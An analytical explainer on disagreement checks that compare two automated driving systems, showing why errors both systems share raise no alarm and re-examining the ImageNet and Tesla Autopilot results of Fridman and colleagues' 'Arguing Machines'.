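# Shared errors that a disagreement check between two driving systems cannot detect

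## How a disagreement check between two driving systems works

An automated driving system turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. It sometimes makes mistakes, and while the car is moving there is no known correct answer to check each decision against. Engineers of dependable computers have long dealt with the same problem by running two or more systems side by side and comparing the results. A disagreement check applies this method to driving. It compares the outputs of two driving systems on the same input and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set tolerance.

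The primary system drives the car, and the secondary system runs beside it for comparison. These names come from *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017), which describes a neural network running beside Tesla's Autopilot. The check measures the difference between the two systems' decisions, so it works without the right answer and is easy to add to a system whose inner workings only the manufacturer knows. But if both systems make the same wrong decision, the check finds no difference and raises no alarm. How far the absence of an alarm can be trusted therefore depends on how often the two systems fail in the same way.

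Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) with a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead and no room to pass. If it brakes without delay, it must decelerate at 4 m/s² or more to stop in time (20² / (2 × 50)). Each system either brakes or holds speed. If the car holds speed, it hits the stopped vehicle after 2.5 seconds.

### From two outputs to one alarm

Braking decisions are easy to compare because they are yes-or-no. Comparing other outputs takes some arithmetic. For steering, the check can subtract one system's angle from the other's. Fridman and colleagues added up these differences over one second, so that a brief twitch had little effect on the total.

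Planned paths take slightly more work to compare. Autoware's *Planning component design*, the documentation of an open-source driving program, defines the planned trajectory as a path plus a speed profile, so it gives the car's planned position at each moment. The check can then measure the gap between the two systems' planned positions at the same moment. In the stopped-vehicle scene, a plan to hold speed and a plan to brake at 4 m/s² are 2 metres apart after one second and 12.5 metres apart after two and a half. The check can calculate both gaps immediately, without waiting for the car to carry out either plan. The result depends on how far ahead the check compares the plans. With a tolerance of 3 metres and a horizon of one second, it would count these two plans as agreeing.

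Some checks compare what the systems detect rather than what they decide. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built one for a 1:8 scale model car. One component lists the objects it detects in ordinary camera images, and the other lists those it detects in data from a LiDAR camera, which measures distance with laser light. The check first discards every object outside a region of interest around the car. The region's size depends on speed, steering angle and other factors. The check then compares each object on one list with each object on the other by class, distance, width and height. Two objects match if the differences are below their thresholds. If an object still has no match when a time limit runs out, the check raises an alarm by switching a single flag from true to false. The time limit allows for the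 different rates at which the two sensors deliver data.

Two empty lists count as consistent, which is reasonable on an empty road but also leaves the flag at true when a stopped vehicle is missing from both lists. Aslam and colleagues tried three scenes on the model car: a wooden dummy inside the region, detected only by the LiDAR camera (inconsistent); the same dummy outside the region (consistent); and a traffic light that both components detected (consistent). No scene contained an object that both components missed.

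Comparing lists also does not check later steps, such as planning. Both systems may list the stopped vehicle, and the primary system may still plan to hold its speed.

Whatever output the check compares, someone has to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. A tight tolerance produces alarms over differences that do not matter, while a loose one lets real errors through. Designers often also require a disagreement to persist, so that a momentary one does not make the car brake, but this rule can block a needed intervention. In one encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a comparison of safety monitors for driving, a monitor had to give its warning in three consecutive updates before it could intervene. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. That monitor measured a single system's uncertainty, but a disagreement check with the same rule could fail in the same way.

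### The five cases

Sorting the outcomes requires a reference, an independent standard for whether a decision is right or wrong, such as a human label or what later happened on the road. This reference is not available to the check itself. In the stopped-vehicle scene, the reference is simple because only braking hard enough is right. With a tolerance of 1 m/s², five cases are possible.

| Case | Primary system | Secondary system | Alarm? | Name |
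|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | brakes at 4 m/s² | brakes at 4 m/s² | No | Correct agreement |
| Only the primary wrong | holds speed | brakes at 4 m/s² | Yes | Correct detection |
| Only the secondary wrong | brakes at 4 m/s² | holds speed | Yes | False alarm |
| Both wrong, different outputs | holds speed | brakes at 2 m/s² | Yes | Joint failure, with an alarm |
| Both wrong, matching outputs | holds speed | holds speed | No | Joint failure, shared error and miss |

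A miss, or false negative, is a case in which the primary system is wrong and the check raises no alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the primary system is right. A joint failure is any case in which both systems are wrong, whether or not their outputs match. If the outputs match within the tolerance, the joint failure is a shared error.

The check misses every shared error, but it can also miss an error that only one system makes. Suppose the primary system plans to brake at 3.5 m/s² and the secondary at 4.2 m/s². The secondary's plan stops the car in time, while the primary's ends in a collision at about 25 km/h. The check raises no alarm because the plans differ by only 0.7 m/s², which is within its tolerance. A tighter tolerance would catch this error, but no tolerance would catch an error where both systems hold speed when they should brake, because their plans would agree.

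The case in the fourth row can occur only if the systems give graded outputs. If the only possible outputs were "brake" and "hold speed", two wrong systems would always give the same wrong output, so every joint failure would be a shared error.

Some related work uses "false alarm" differently. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for a single driving model that states its intended manoeuvre in words and then produces a trajectory. An alarm from this monitor is correct if the words and the trajectory are inconsistent, and false if they are consistent. By that standard, the third row of the table would be a correct detection because the two outputs differ, but judged by the reference it is a false alarm. When a publication reports a low false-alarm rate, it is worth checking which definition it uses.

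### What an alarm can set off

The mildest response to a disagreement is a warning. Fridman and colleagues' car displayed one on a screen, and the driver could then take over. A disengagement is the moment when the driver takes control or the automated system hands it back. A warning requires an attentive driver and enough time to react. In the stopped-vehicle scene, the driver has at most 2.5 seconds to read it, look up and brake.

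The car can also respond by itself. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a graded set of fallbacks for a planner whose output fails a safety test. The car can continue on the last planned trajectory, switch to a prepared fail-safe trajectory, or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), the car has several channels, each a separate driving system, and an arbiter can keep the current channel, switch to another, or take an escape trajectory once a safety indicator falls to a danger threshold.

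Switching to the secondary system on every alarm would be a poor rule, because an alarm does not show which system is wrong. Switching would help in the second row of the table. In the third it would replace a right decision with a wrong one, and in the fourth the car would still hit the stopped vehicle, at about 51 km/h. A third system can break the tie. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, gives the example of a camera, a radar and a lidar that each produce a decision on whether to brake. If the camera and the radar disagree, the lidar's decision must match one of theirs, and the car follows the majority.

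An alarm must also override competing commands to change how the car drives. In another encounter in *AutoAgent0*, a rule-based monitor requested braking when animals crossed the road. The system instead chose the nominal plan, which had a higher score, and later braking did not prevent collisions. From outside the car, an overridden alarm is hard to distinguish from a failure to raise one.

Finally, the alarm may leave the car's driving unchanged and only mark the scene for storage, so that engineers can review it later or use it for training. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with being the first to explicitly propose selecting data this way on mass-produced cars, under the name "shadow mode".

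### On the road and on recordings

Disagreement checks can run in a moving car, where the result can affect control of the car, or on stored data, where it cannot. This distinction matters for much of the evidence on these checks.

The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a mode in which the sensors and computers run but the software is not connected to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Researchers can compare the software's decisions with the actual driving, and a wrong decision harms nobody.

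Fully offline work starts from a driving recording, which *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) defines as a log of all sensor data and module outputs between two points in time. Engineers can replay the recording into a new version of a module, such as a traffic-light detector, and collect new results from old images. There is no time pressure, so a quick alarm is unnecessary. More importantly, engineers have a reference, because people can label the scene and the recording includes what happened next.

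A recording does not change when the secondary system chooses a different action from the primary. If the primary held its speed and the secondary would have braked, the later frames still show the approach at full speed, so every comparison after the first difference concerns a situation that the secondary would not have got into. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes a way around this. It compares a human-driven vehicle in recorded traffic with the automated system under test. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the method marks a trigger point and switches to a traffic simulation, where other road users can react. Engineers can also go back to before the trigger point and vary the traffic, for instance by making it more aggressive.

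### Two right answers that differ

The table assumes that only one decision is right, and the scene was built to make that true. Classical work on redundant software makes the same assumption. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) considers several programs written to one specification and run in parallel. If the programs are deterministic and their results differ, at least one must be faulty.

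A driving scene can allow more than one acceptable plan. If a vehicle has stopped ahead and the lanes on both sides of it are free, the primary system may plan to pass on the left and the secondary on the right. Their paths lie several metres apart, so the check raises an alarm even though neither system has made a mistake. Averaging the two plans would send the car straight into the stopped vehicle. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) use this example of an obstacle with a safe way round on each side in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. Disagreement is evidence that something may be wrong, but the evidence is weaker when the scene allows more acceptable plans.

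Voting has the same problem. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) contrasts voting among program versions, which requires a single correct output, with recovery blocks, an older scheme in which a backup takes over if the first result fails a test. Recovery blocks allow different correct outputs. Mobileye's design for graded decisions resembles recovery blocks. Three systems may choose left, right and straight on, which leaves no majority, so a component called the Guardian checks whether the primary system's plan is valid. If it is not, the car switches to the Fallback.

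Fu and colleagues use the similarity between channels as one signal among several, but do not consider it sufficient by itself. Their design also tests each channel's plan for collisions in every channel's world model, its internal map of the objects around the car. Three channels require nine tests, and two would require four. Passing on the left and passing on the right both test as safe, so the difference between them no longer causes a false alarm. However, if the stopped vehicle is missing from both systems' world models, a plan to drive straight on passes all four tests, so the added tests do not detect the shared error.

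### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison of object lists from the model car to a full-sized one, and from two perception models to several. The system first calculates a Safe Zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. The comparison includes only objects inside this zone, which avoids many alarms over distant objects that a LiDAR may detect but a camera may not.

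Each perception model produces a list of objects. A component called the Function Monitor compares the lists by class, distance and size, using thresholds from a formal hazard analysis. If the differences stay within the thresholds, the lists go on to fusion, the step that merges them into one picture of the surroundings. If not, the monitor raises a safety flag. A voter then excludes the inconsistent model, fusion continues with the others, and the car records the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs. A majority of the models must confirm each perceived object in the zone before the system passes it on.

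Suppose three models encounter the stopped vehicle. If two list it, the voter drops the one that missed it and the car can brake. If only one lists it, the voter drops the one model that was right, though the check still flags the disagreement and starts recording. If none of the three lists it, the voter has no object to confirm.

Aslam and colleagues tested the design in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, with one model for the camera and one for the LiDAR. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the LiDAR model registered a few points and assigned no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the system flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. This shows that the comparison works in a real vehicle. It does not test the exclusion of an inconsistent model, the most distinctive part of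 the design, because two models that disagree have no majority. It is also debatable whether the stop was a correct detection, since "truck" was wrong but the box was in the way and braking for it was reasonable.

The cage also has an Anomaly Monitor, which looks for scenes unlike the training data rather than comparing models with one another. It is meant to hand perception over to a simpler program that finds objects in LiDAR data by fixed geometric rules. In the test, a person lay on the road in front of the car, a posture absent from the training data, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. After the perception model was retrained on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor did not trigger. In principle, such a monitor could flag a scene even when all the perception models fail together. However, Aslam and colleagues tested it separately from the Function Monitor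 and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler program.

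## Why a shared error leaves no trace in the comparison

Suppose both systems hold speed on an empty road, which is right. A minute later both hold speed with a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead, which is wrong. The check receives only the two systems' outputs, which are both "hold speed" each time, so it must give the same result in both cases.

### The argument in steps

1. The check is a rule. It takes the primary's output and the secondary's output and returns "alarm" or "no alarm".
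2. When both systems are right, their outputs match. When they make a shared error, their outputs also match, and the wrong output in one scene may be the right output in another.
3. A rule that receives the same two outputs returns the same result, whatever the scene. It therefore cannot separate the shared error from the correct agreement.

A rule that raises an alarm whenever both systems hold speed would catch the shared error in front of the stopped vehicle, but it would also raise alarms throughout ordinary driving. A more elaborate formula does not help, because it still starts from the same two outputs. Raising alarms at random on matching outputs does not help either, because an alarm is just as likely on the empty road as in front of the stopped vehicle.

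Engineers may know from labelled recordings that when both systems decide to hold speed, they are wrong in, say, one scene out of 10,000. The engineers then know how large the risk is, but the check still cannot identify the scene in which both systems are wrong.

Software testers knew this argument in the 1980s. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes a study by Knight and Susan Brilliant of "comparison testing", in which engineers run several versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate any difference. Brilliant and Knight point out that this method cannot distinguish inputs on which two versions fail identically from inputs on which neither fails. Compiler testers face the same limit. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) describes a tool that looks for differences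 between two groups of compiled programs, and acknowledges that the tool misses bugs in components common to both groups. The tool's developers accept this because the comparison doesn't require anyone to specify the correct result.

### Adding more scenes or confidence scores

A long record of outputs can sometimes reveal errors that a single pair of outputs cannot. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that uses only the answers of two or more systems to a series of yes-or-no questions. The alarm tests whether any answer key would let every system meet a minimum standard, such as being right on more than half of the questions of each type.

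The method also applies to braking. In an invented example of 100 scenes, the primary system brakes in 80 and the secondary in 20. To meet the standard, each system must be right in more than half of the scenes that need braking and more than half of those that do not. The primary holds speed in only 20 scenes, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 40 scenes call for holding speed, which means more than 60 need braking. The secondary brakes in only 20 scenes, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 40 need braking. These conditions cannot both hold, so we can conclude without labeling any scenes that at least one system is below standard.

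Suppose both systems brake in the same 20 of 100 scenes. They are both right every time if exactly those 20 scenes needed braking, and both wrong every time if exactly the other 80 did. The record is the same in either case. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept that their alarm can prove that something is wrong but never that all the systems are working, and that it detects nothing if they all malfunction in the same way. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, gives the example of two experts taking a test. If they disagree, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on everything, any score from all right to all wrong remains possible.

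Many systems also produce a confidence score, so a check could flag agreed decisions in which both systems were unsure. This helps only to the extent that systems are less confident when they are wrong together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small, exploratory comparison of language models in which models from two companies were still highly confident on difficult questions that they answered with the same wrong option. In one pairing, their average confidence on these questions was about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1. That pairing had only 12 such questions, and language models are not driving systems, so the result is a reason for caution about confidence scores but does not show how confident driving systems would be when they share an error.

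### Three kinds of miss

If the check compares outputs exactly, every error it misses is a shared error. It stays silent only when the two systems' outputs are the same, so if the primary is wrong, the secondary is wrong in the same way. Real checks are looser, and two other kinds of miss arise in practice.

An error can be smaller than the tolerance, as in the earlier example of a primary that braked at 3.5 m/s² when the car needed 4. The steering check by Fridman and colleagues limits each steering angle to between −10 and +10 degrees, divides it by 10, and adds up the differences between the two systems over 30 samples, which take one second. At the setting they highlight, the check raises an alarm only if the total exceeds 10. A steady difference of up to about 3.3 degrees therefore raises no alarm, nor does a 10-degree difference that lasts less than a third of a second. The limit on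 the angles also hides some differences. If one system asks for 12 degrees and the other for 30, the check records both as 10.

The check can also miss an error in something it does not compare. In that experiment, Autopilot controlled both steering and speed, but the secondary network produced only a steering angle. On a straight road with a stopped vehicle ahead, both systems may steer straight, so the steering difference is zero whether or not Autopilot brakes. The secondary network has made no speed error because it has no output for speed, so a miss of this kind is not evidence for or against the two systems failing together.

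Engineers can reduce both of these by tightening the tolerance or choosing a secondary system that also plans the speed. Neither change helps detect an exact shared error, because the difference between the two outputs is zero.

Graded outputs seldom match exactly, so a very tight tolerance would flag most shared errors, along with many correct agreements. Suppose the primary plans to brake at 0 m/s² and the secondary at 0.3, and both are wrong. A tolerance of 0.2 would flag this shared error, but two systems that are both right will also differ by a few tenths. If the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s² in both groups, cutting the tolerance from 1 to 0.5 flags half of the shared errors and half of the correct agreements. A newly flagged scene would then be no more likely to contain an error than one picked at random from the scenes where the systems had agreed.

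Responding better to alarms does not help either. A human reviewer who checked every alarm and always found the right answer would remove every error that raised an alarm. But a shared error raises no alarm, so it would never reach the reviewer.

### The ImageNet experiment

Fridman and colleagues tested the idea on photographs before they applied it to driving, and readers can count the shared errors from the published totals. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The primary system was ResNet-50 and the secondary was VGG-16, both neural networks for image recognition. Each network output the class to which it gave the highest probability, and the check raised an alarm if the two classes differed. Both networks are about a decade old and newer ones make fewer errors, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the counting method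 works for any pair.

Fridman and colleagues found that by this measure, known as top-1 error, ResNet was wrong on 25.2% of the images and VGG on 29.0%. The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%. The researchers counted every disagreement as corrected, without using a real reviewer, and an error of 10.7% remained.

These four percentages determine the size of every group. Since the imagined reviewer corrects all the disagreements, the 10.7% of images that are still wrong must be ones on which the networks agreed on a wrong answer. The networks agreed on 76.7%, so both were right on 66.0%. VGG was right on 71.0% in all, so it alone was right on 5.0%. ResNet was right on 74.8%, so it alone was right on 8.8%. On the remaining 9.5%, both were wrong but gave different answers. All the figures in this table except the 10.7% are calculated from the published totals.

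| Outcome | Share of images | Approximate number | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | 33,000 | No |
| Only ResNet wrong | 5.0% | 2,500 | Yes |
| Only VGG wrong | 8.8% | 4,400 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | 4,750 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | 5,350 | No |

Fridman and colleagues also report that 57.6% of ResNet's errors raised an alarm (recall) and that ResNet was wrong on 62.4% of alarms (precision). The table gives 57.5% and 62.2%, which match to within rounding.

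The check therefore missed 42.4% of ResNet's errors. Agreement was still somewhat informative. ResNet alone was wrong 25.2% of the time, but when both networks agreed, their answer was wrong about 14% of the time (10.7 / 76.7).

The table also shows that VGG was wrong on four out of five images that ResNet got wrong (20.2 / 25.2). This qualifies the conclusion Fridman and colleagues draw from the experiment that the two networks do not fail in the same way. In about two thirds of the errors that the check caught, the networks made different mistakes, and in only one third did VGG have the right answer. With a thousand classes to choose from, two networks can easily be wrong in different ways. In a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, two systems that are both wrong always agree, so a check on two braking systems with the same rates of separate and joint failure would miss about 80%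 of the primary's errors instead of 42%.

Even with a thousand classes to choose from, the networks gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their joint failures (10.7 / 20.2). If each had picked its wrong answer at random, they would have matched on about 10 images, not 5,350. Some images evidently lead both networks to the same mistake. Language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time on one benchmark and 42% on another. Random choice would have produced a match a third of the time on the first and 13% on the second. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so replacing ResNet and VGG with better networks would reduce errors but not necessarily make the remaining ones easier to catch.

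### Doubts about the labels

The 10.7% depends on ImageNet's labels, some of which are wrong. If an image of a wolf is labelled "husky" and both networks classify it as "wolf", the experiment counts their correct answers as a shared error. Images that are hard for networks to classify seem especially likely to be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet images from a benchmark of difficult cases. In an earlier relabelling project, human raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these images, compared with 6% for the whole validation set.

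*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a relabelling of ImageNet, finds more than one valid label for 33.3% of the images. On these images, two networks can disagree and both be right, or agree on a valid label that isn't the official one.

Both problems make 10.7% look like an overestimate of the real shared errors, but mistaken labels can also hide shared errors. Networks trained on mistaken labels can learn to repeat the mistakes, and when both networks give the same wrong answer as the label, the experiment counts them both as right. The net effect is unclear without relabelling the images on which the networks agree. Wrong labels affect only the count of shared errors, because the check cannot tell right agreement from wrong agreement under any set of labels.

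### Whether disagreement can improve accuracy "arbitrarily"

In the abstract of the 2018 version of their paper, Fridman and colleagues claim that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve the accuracy" of the whole system, given human supervision of the disagreements. This is false for a fixed pair of systems and an exact comparison, because the final error cannot fall below the shared-error rate. For ResNet and VGG, that rate is 10.7%, however good the reviewer is. If the reviewer were wrong on 5% of the disagreements, the final error would be about 11.9%.

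The claim holds on some readings. Fridman and colleagues describe the tolerance as a control that trades human effort against error. With graded outputs, one can tighten it until nearly every case goes to the reviewer and the error approaches the reviewer's own. One can also change the secondary system. A copy of ResNet would never disagree with it, so the error would stay at 25.2%. A program that named one of the thousand classes at random would disagree with ResNet on 99.9% of the images, and perfect review would reduce the error to about 0.03%. But a low remaining error is impressive only if the reviewer checks few cases, and here the reviewer would check almost all of them because the program ignores the images.

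By that standard the actual result was good. Reviewing less than a quarter of the images removed more than half of ResNet's errors. Sending the imagined reviewer the same number of randomly chosen images lowered the error only to 19.3%, and combining the two networks' predictions without review brought it to 24.4%. In the version of the paper published in 2019, Fridman and colleagues dropped the word "arbitrarily" from the abstract and said only that disagreement is sufficient to improve accuracy, which the experiment supports.

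The paper's headline figure, a fall from 8.0% to 2.8%, is for top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among a network's five most likely. The check still compared only the networks' first choices, so a miss under this measure need not be a joint failure. Both networks may put the same wrong class first, while VGG has the correct class second and ResNet does not have it in its top five. VGG is then right by the top-5 standard, but the check did not compare the part of its output that would have shown the difference.

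### Repairing the two systems

The floor applies to a fixed pair, but engineers can use the disagreements to improve both systems, which can reveal some shared errors. A fault in the secondary may cause it to fail alone in one scene and together with the primary in another. If engineers find and repair the fault after the first scene, the secondary will be right in the second, and the check will flag the primary's error.

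Brilliant and Knight calculated how many test inputs it takes to find a software fault by comparing two programs' outputs. Let *p* be the probability that a fault in one program causes a failure on a random input, and let *r* be the share of those failures in which the other program gives the same wrong output. A tester who knew every correct answer would need 1/*p* inputs on average to find the fault. In the worst case, when the other program never fails alone, comparison takes 1/((1 − *r*)*p*) inputs on average. For a fault that causes a failure once in a million inputs, comparison takes 2 million inputs if half of the failures match and 50 million if 98% do. If all of them match, comparison never finds the fault.

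Complete overlap was very rare in the programs that 27 students wrote separately from one specification, but partial overlap was much more common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found more joint failures than chance would predict.

For driving, this is a reason to keep and study disagreements, but a weaker one than for ordinary software. The calculation assumes that engineers correct each fault as soon as they see it and introduce no new ones. Retraining a neural network on one scene may not correct the fault and may introduce others. Discovering the fault later in some other scene also doesn't help the car that is approaching the stopped vehicle now.

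Fixing the cases where two systems disagree can leave their shared errors in place. Brilliant and Knight note that after exhaustive comparison testing, the programs would never disagree, and any remaining failures would be identical. Suppose engineers corrected ResNet and VGG on all 11,645 images where they differed, and nothing changed on the others. The two networks would agree on every image, so the check would never raise an alarm, but 10.7% of their answers would still be wrong. To find those errors, someone would have to review cases where the networks agreed.

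## What the Tesla Autopilot experiment measured

With ImageNet's labels, researchers can count the errors that two image classifiers share. Fridman and colleagues had no such labels for their driving experiment, because nobody had recorded the right steering angle at each moment. They instead tested whether the check raised an alarm around the time of a disengagement, when Autopilot stopped driving. Their best-known result, 90.4%, therefore measures how well the check predicts disengagements. It is evidence about wrong steering only to the extent that disengagements coincide with wrong steering.

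### The recordings and the second network

The recordings came from a naturalistic driving study, in which people drive as they normally would while equipment in the car records them. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes 29 instrumented vehicles, 23 of them Teslas. The disagreement check used 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 Teslas. The data contained 6,500 disengagements, about one every four minutes. Drivers initiated some of these, and Autopilot initiated others.

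The primary system was the first generation of Autopilot, which is now about a decade old and relied on Mobileye's camera technology. The secondary system was a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, with five convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones. It turned video of the road into a single steering angle. Its input was the differences between frames a third of a second apart, covering the last second of driving, which highlight whatever is moving in the picture, such as lane markings. Fridman and colleagues tried five input formats, and this one gave the smallest steering error.

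Most driving is nearly straight, so a network trained on every frame would be biased towards small steering angles. To prevent this, the researchers capped the number of frames for each degree of steering between −10 and +10. That left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation, out of 45 million. At 30 frames per second, the network learned from less than an hour of the 420 hours of recorded video.

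### The alarm rule

The check adds up the capped and scaled steering differences over one second and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 10. Suppose Autopilot steers 2 degrees left while the network would steer 4 degrees right. Divided by 10, the angles differ by 0.6, so the 30 samples add up to 18 if neither system changes its angle. The total passes 10 after 17 samples, a little over half a second. The quickest possible alarm takes six samples, or 0.2 seconds, and occurs when the two systems each steer at least 10 degrees in opposite directions. The researchers presumably took the absolute value of each difference before adding, since otherwise a difference to the left would cancel one to the right, but this step is not in the published description.

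Fridman and colleagues also ran the check live in a Tesla Model S, using its own dashboard camera, with a delay of less than 200 milliseconds between camera and screen. In a demonstration during the evening rush hour, they found that it appeared to work reliably and warned the driver of difficult situations several times. They did not report the number of alarms, so the 90.4% figure comes only from the recordings.

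### Two meanings of 90.4%

The researchers defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. They drew one-second windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving, and ran the check on each window. A false accept meant that the check raised an alarm in ordinary driving, and a false reject meant that it failed to raise one in a disengagement period. The mean of the two error rates was lowest, at 0.096, with a threshold of 10. At that rate, the check would be right about 904 times in a set of 1,000 windows, half of each kind.

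In the abstract of the 2019 version, Fridman and colleagues instead write that the system can predict "90.4% of system disengagements that were labeled by human as challenging". That is a share of disengagements, while the evaluation measured accuracy on a balanced set of windows. The two figures are equal only if the two error rates are equal. With 5% false accepts and 14.2% false rejects, the mean error rate would still be 9.6%, but the check would flag only 85.8% of the disengagement windows, compared with 95% if the rates were reversed.

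The share of windows that a check flags does not determine the share of disengagements it detects. Each disengagement period lasts six seconds, so a check that missed one window in ten could still raise at least one alarm before every disengagement, or it could flag every window around nine disengagements and none around the tenth. The mention of human labels is also puzzling, because in the body of the paper Fridman and colleagues describe no labelling and treat all 6,500 disengagements as cases that a human could handle better.

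Another problem is that an alarm in the second after the disengagement does not predict anything. The live system read the steering angle from the car's internal data network, and a caption in the 2019 paper describes this signal as coming from "Autopilot or Human". Once the driver has taken over, the check therefore compares the neural network with the driver. The recorded steering data probably also came from the driver after a disengagement, because Autopilot gives no steering commands when it is off.

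This problem could inflate the result only slightly. If both error rates are 9.6%, the windows are spread evenly over the six seconds, and the check flags every window in the last second, it must also flag about 88% of the earlier windows to reach 90.4% overall.

Drivers may also have affected the angle just before the disengagement. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which covers 98 trips by two drivers in the same MIT study, reports that even small steering-wheel rotations and speed changes cause Autopilot to disengage. If a driver turns the wheel to take over, that movement may both end Autopilot's control and create the difference that sets off the alarm.

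### About one alarm in five

Disengagement periods made up half of the test windows but only a small part of the driving. If all 6,500 periods fall within the 420 hours of driving and do not overlap, they take up 39,000 of 1,512,000 seconds, or about 2.6%. The following table applies an error rate of 9.6% to both groups.

| One-second windows | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement periods | 35,300 | 3,700 | 39,000 |
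| Other driving | 141,400 | 1,331,600 | 1,473,000 |
| Total | 176,700 | 1,335,300 | 1,512,000 |

Only about 20% of the alarms fall in a disengagement period. The check would be in alarm for about seven seconds of every minute, which is a lot for a driver who is supposed to take each warning seriously. It would still be right about 90.4% of the time, but a check that never raised an alarm would be right 97.4% of the time, because disengagements are rare. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and Fridman and colleagues had reason to balance their windows.

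A given second of driving has a 2.6% chance of falling within a disengagement period. That chance rises to 20% if the check raises an alarm and drops to about 0.3% if it doesn't.

The one-in-five figure depends heavily on the two error rates being equal. With 5% false accepts and 14.2% false rejects, about 31% of alarms would be correct, and reversing the rates would lower that to about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the test windows were typical of the driving they came from. It counts each second of alarm separately, but a driver would experience several consecutive seconds as one warning. There could therefore be far fewer warnings than alarm seconds, and the share that were correct could differ.

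Fridman and colleagues also intended to use the disagreement check to find difficult scenes in recordings and add them to the training data. False alarms matter less for this use because nobody has to react to them at speed. Engineers can already find disengagements in the car's log, so the alarms without a disengagement may be the most useful, although the evaluation counts them as mistakes.

### How shared errors escape the count

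The evaluation does not measure whether Autopilot's steering was right. In the table below, "same" means the network's steering is close enough to Autopilot's that the check does not flag a disagreement.

| Autopilot's steering | Network's steering | Disengagement? | Result in the evaluation | Result judged by the steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Different | Yes | Correct alarm | Alarm over a real error |
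| Wrong | Different | No | False alarm | Alarm over a real error |
| Wrong | Same | Yes | Missed disengagement | Miss |
| Wrong | Same | No | Correct silence | Miss |
| Right | Same | Yes | Missed disengagement | Correct agreement |
| Right | Different | Yes | Correct alarm | False alarm |

A shared error appears in the third and fourth rows. If the driver takes over, the error counts against the check, but it looks the same as a case in which Autopilot steered correctly and the driver took over for another reason. If the driver does not take over, the error counts as a success.

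These uncounted errors could outnumber the counted ones. Suppose Autopilot and the network made a shared error in 1% of the seconds outside the disengagement periods. That would be about 14,700 seconds, four times the 3,700 seconds that the check missed in the table of windows, yet the published error rate would be the same. The 1% is hypothetical, and the experiment's data can't be used to estimate the real figure.

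Fridman and colleagues argue that, given how Autopilot works, the car leaves its lane only during an automated lane change or a disengagement. A large steering error that nobody corrected would usually have taken the car out of its lane, so most of the uncounted steering errors must have been small or brief. But staying in the lane is not always right, since the lane may be closed ahead or a vehicle may have stopped in it.

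The count also depends on who is driving. An inattentive driver lets more errors pass, and each missed error that both systems share improves the check's score. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, a sharply critical article about the MIT data, reports that many of the drivers were volunteers recruited through forums, social networks and word of mouth. Drivers of MIT's own cars went through background checks and received more training than ordinary buyers. If these people supervised Autopilot more closely than most owners do, they took over after errors that others would have missed.

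In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, MIT researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and judged the driver sufficiently vigilant in every case. This can't settle the worry about inattentive drivers, because every case in the review began with a disengagement. The sample could not include an error that nobody noticed and that passed without a disengagement.

### Takeovers for other reasons

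The same review also helps estimate how many disengagements involved no error. The researchers found 8,729 "tricky situations" among the 18,928 disengagements. If no disengagement contained more than one, only 46% were tricky. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 6,500 disengagements in the experiment would have been tricky, but the experiment also counted predictions of the others as successes.

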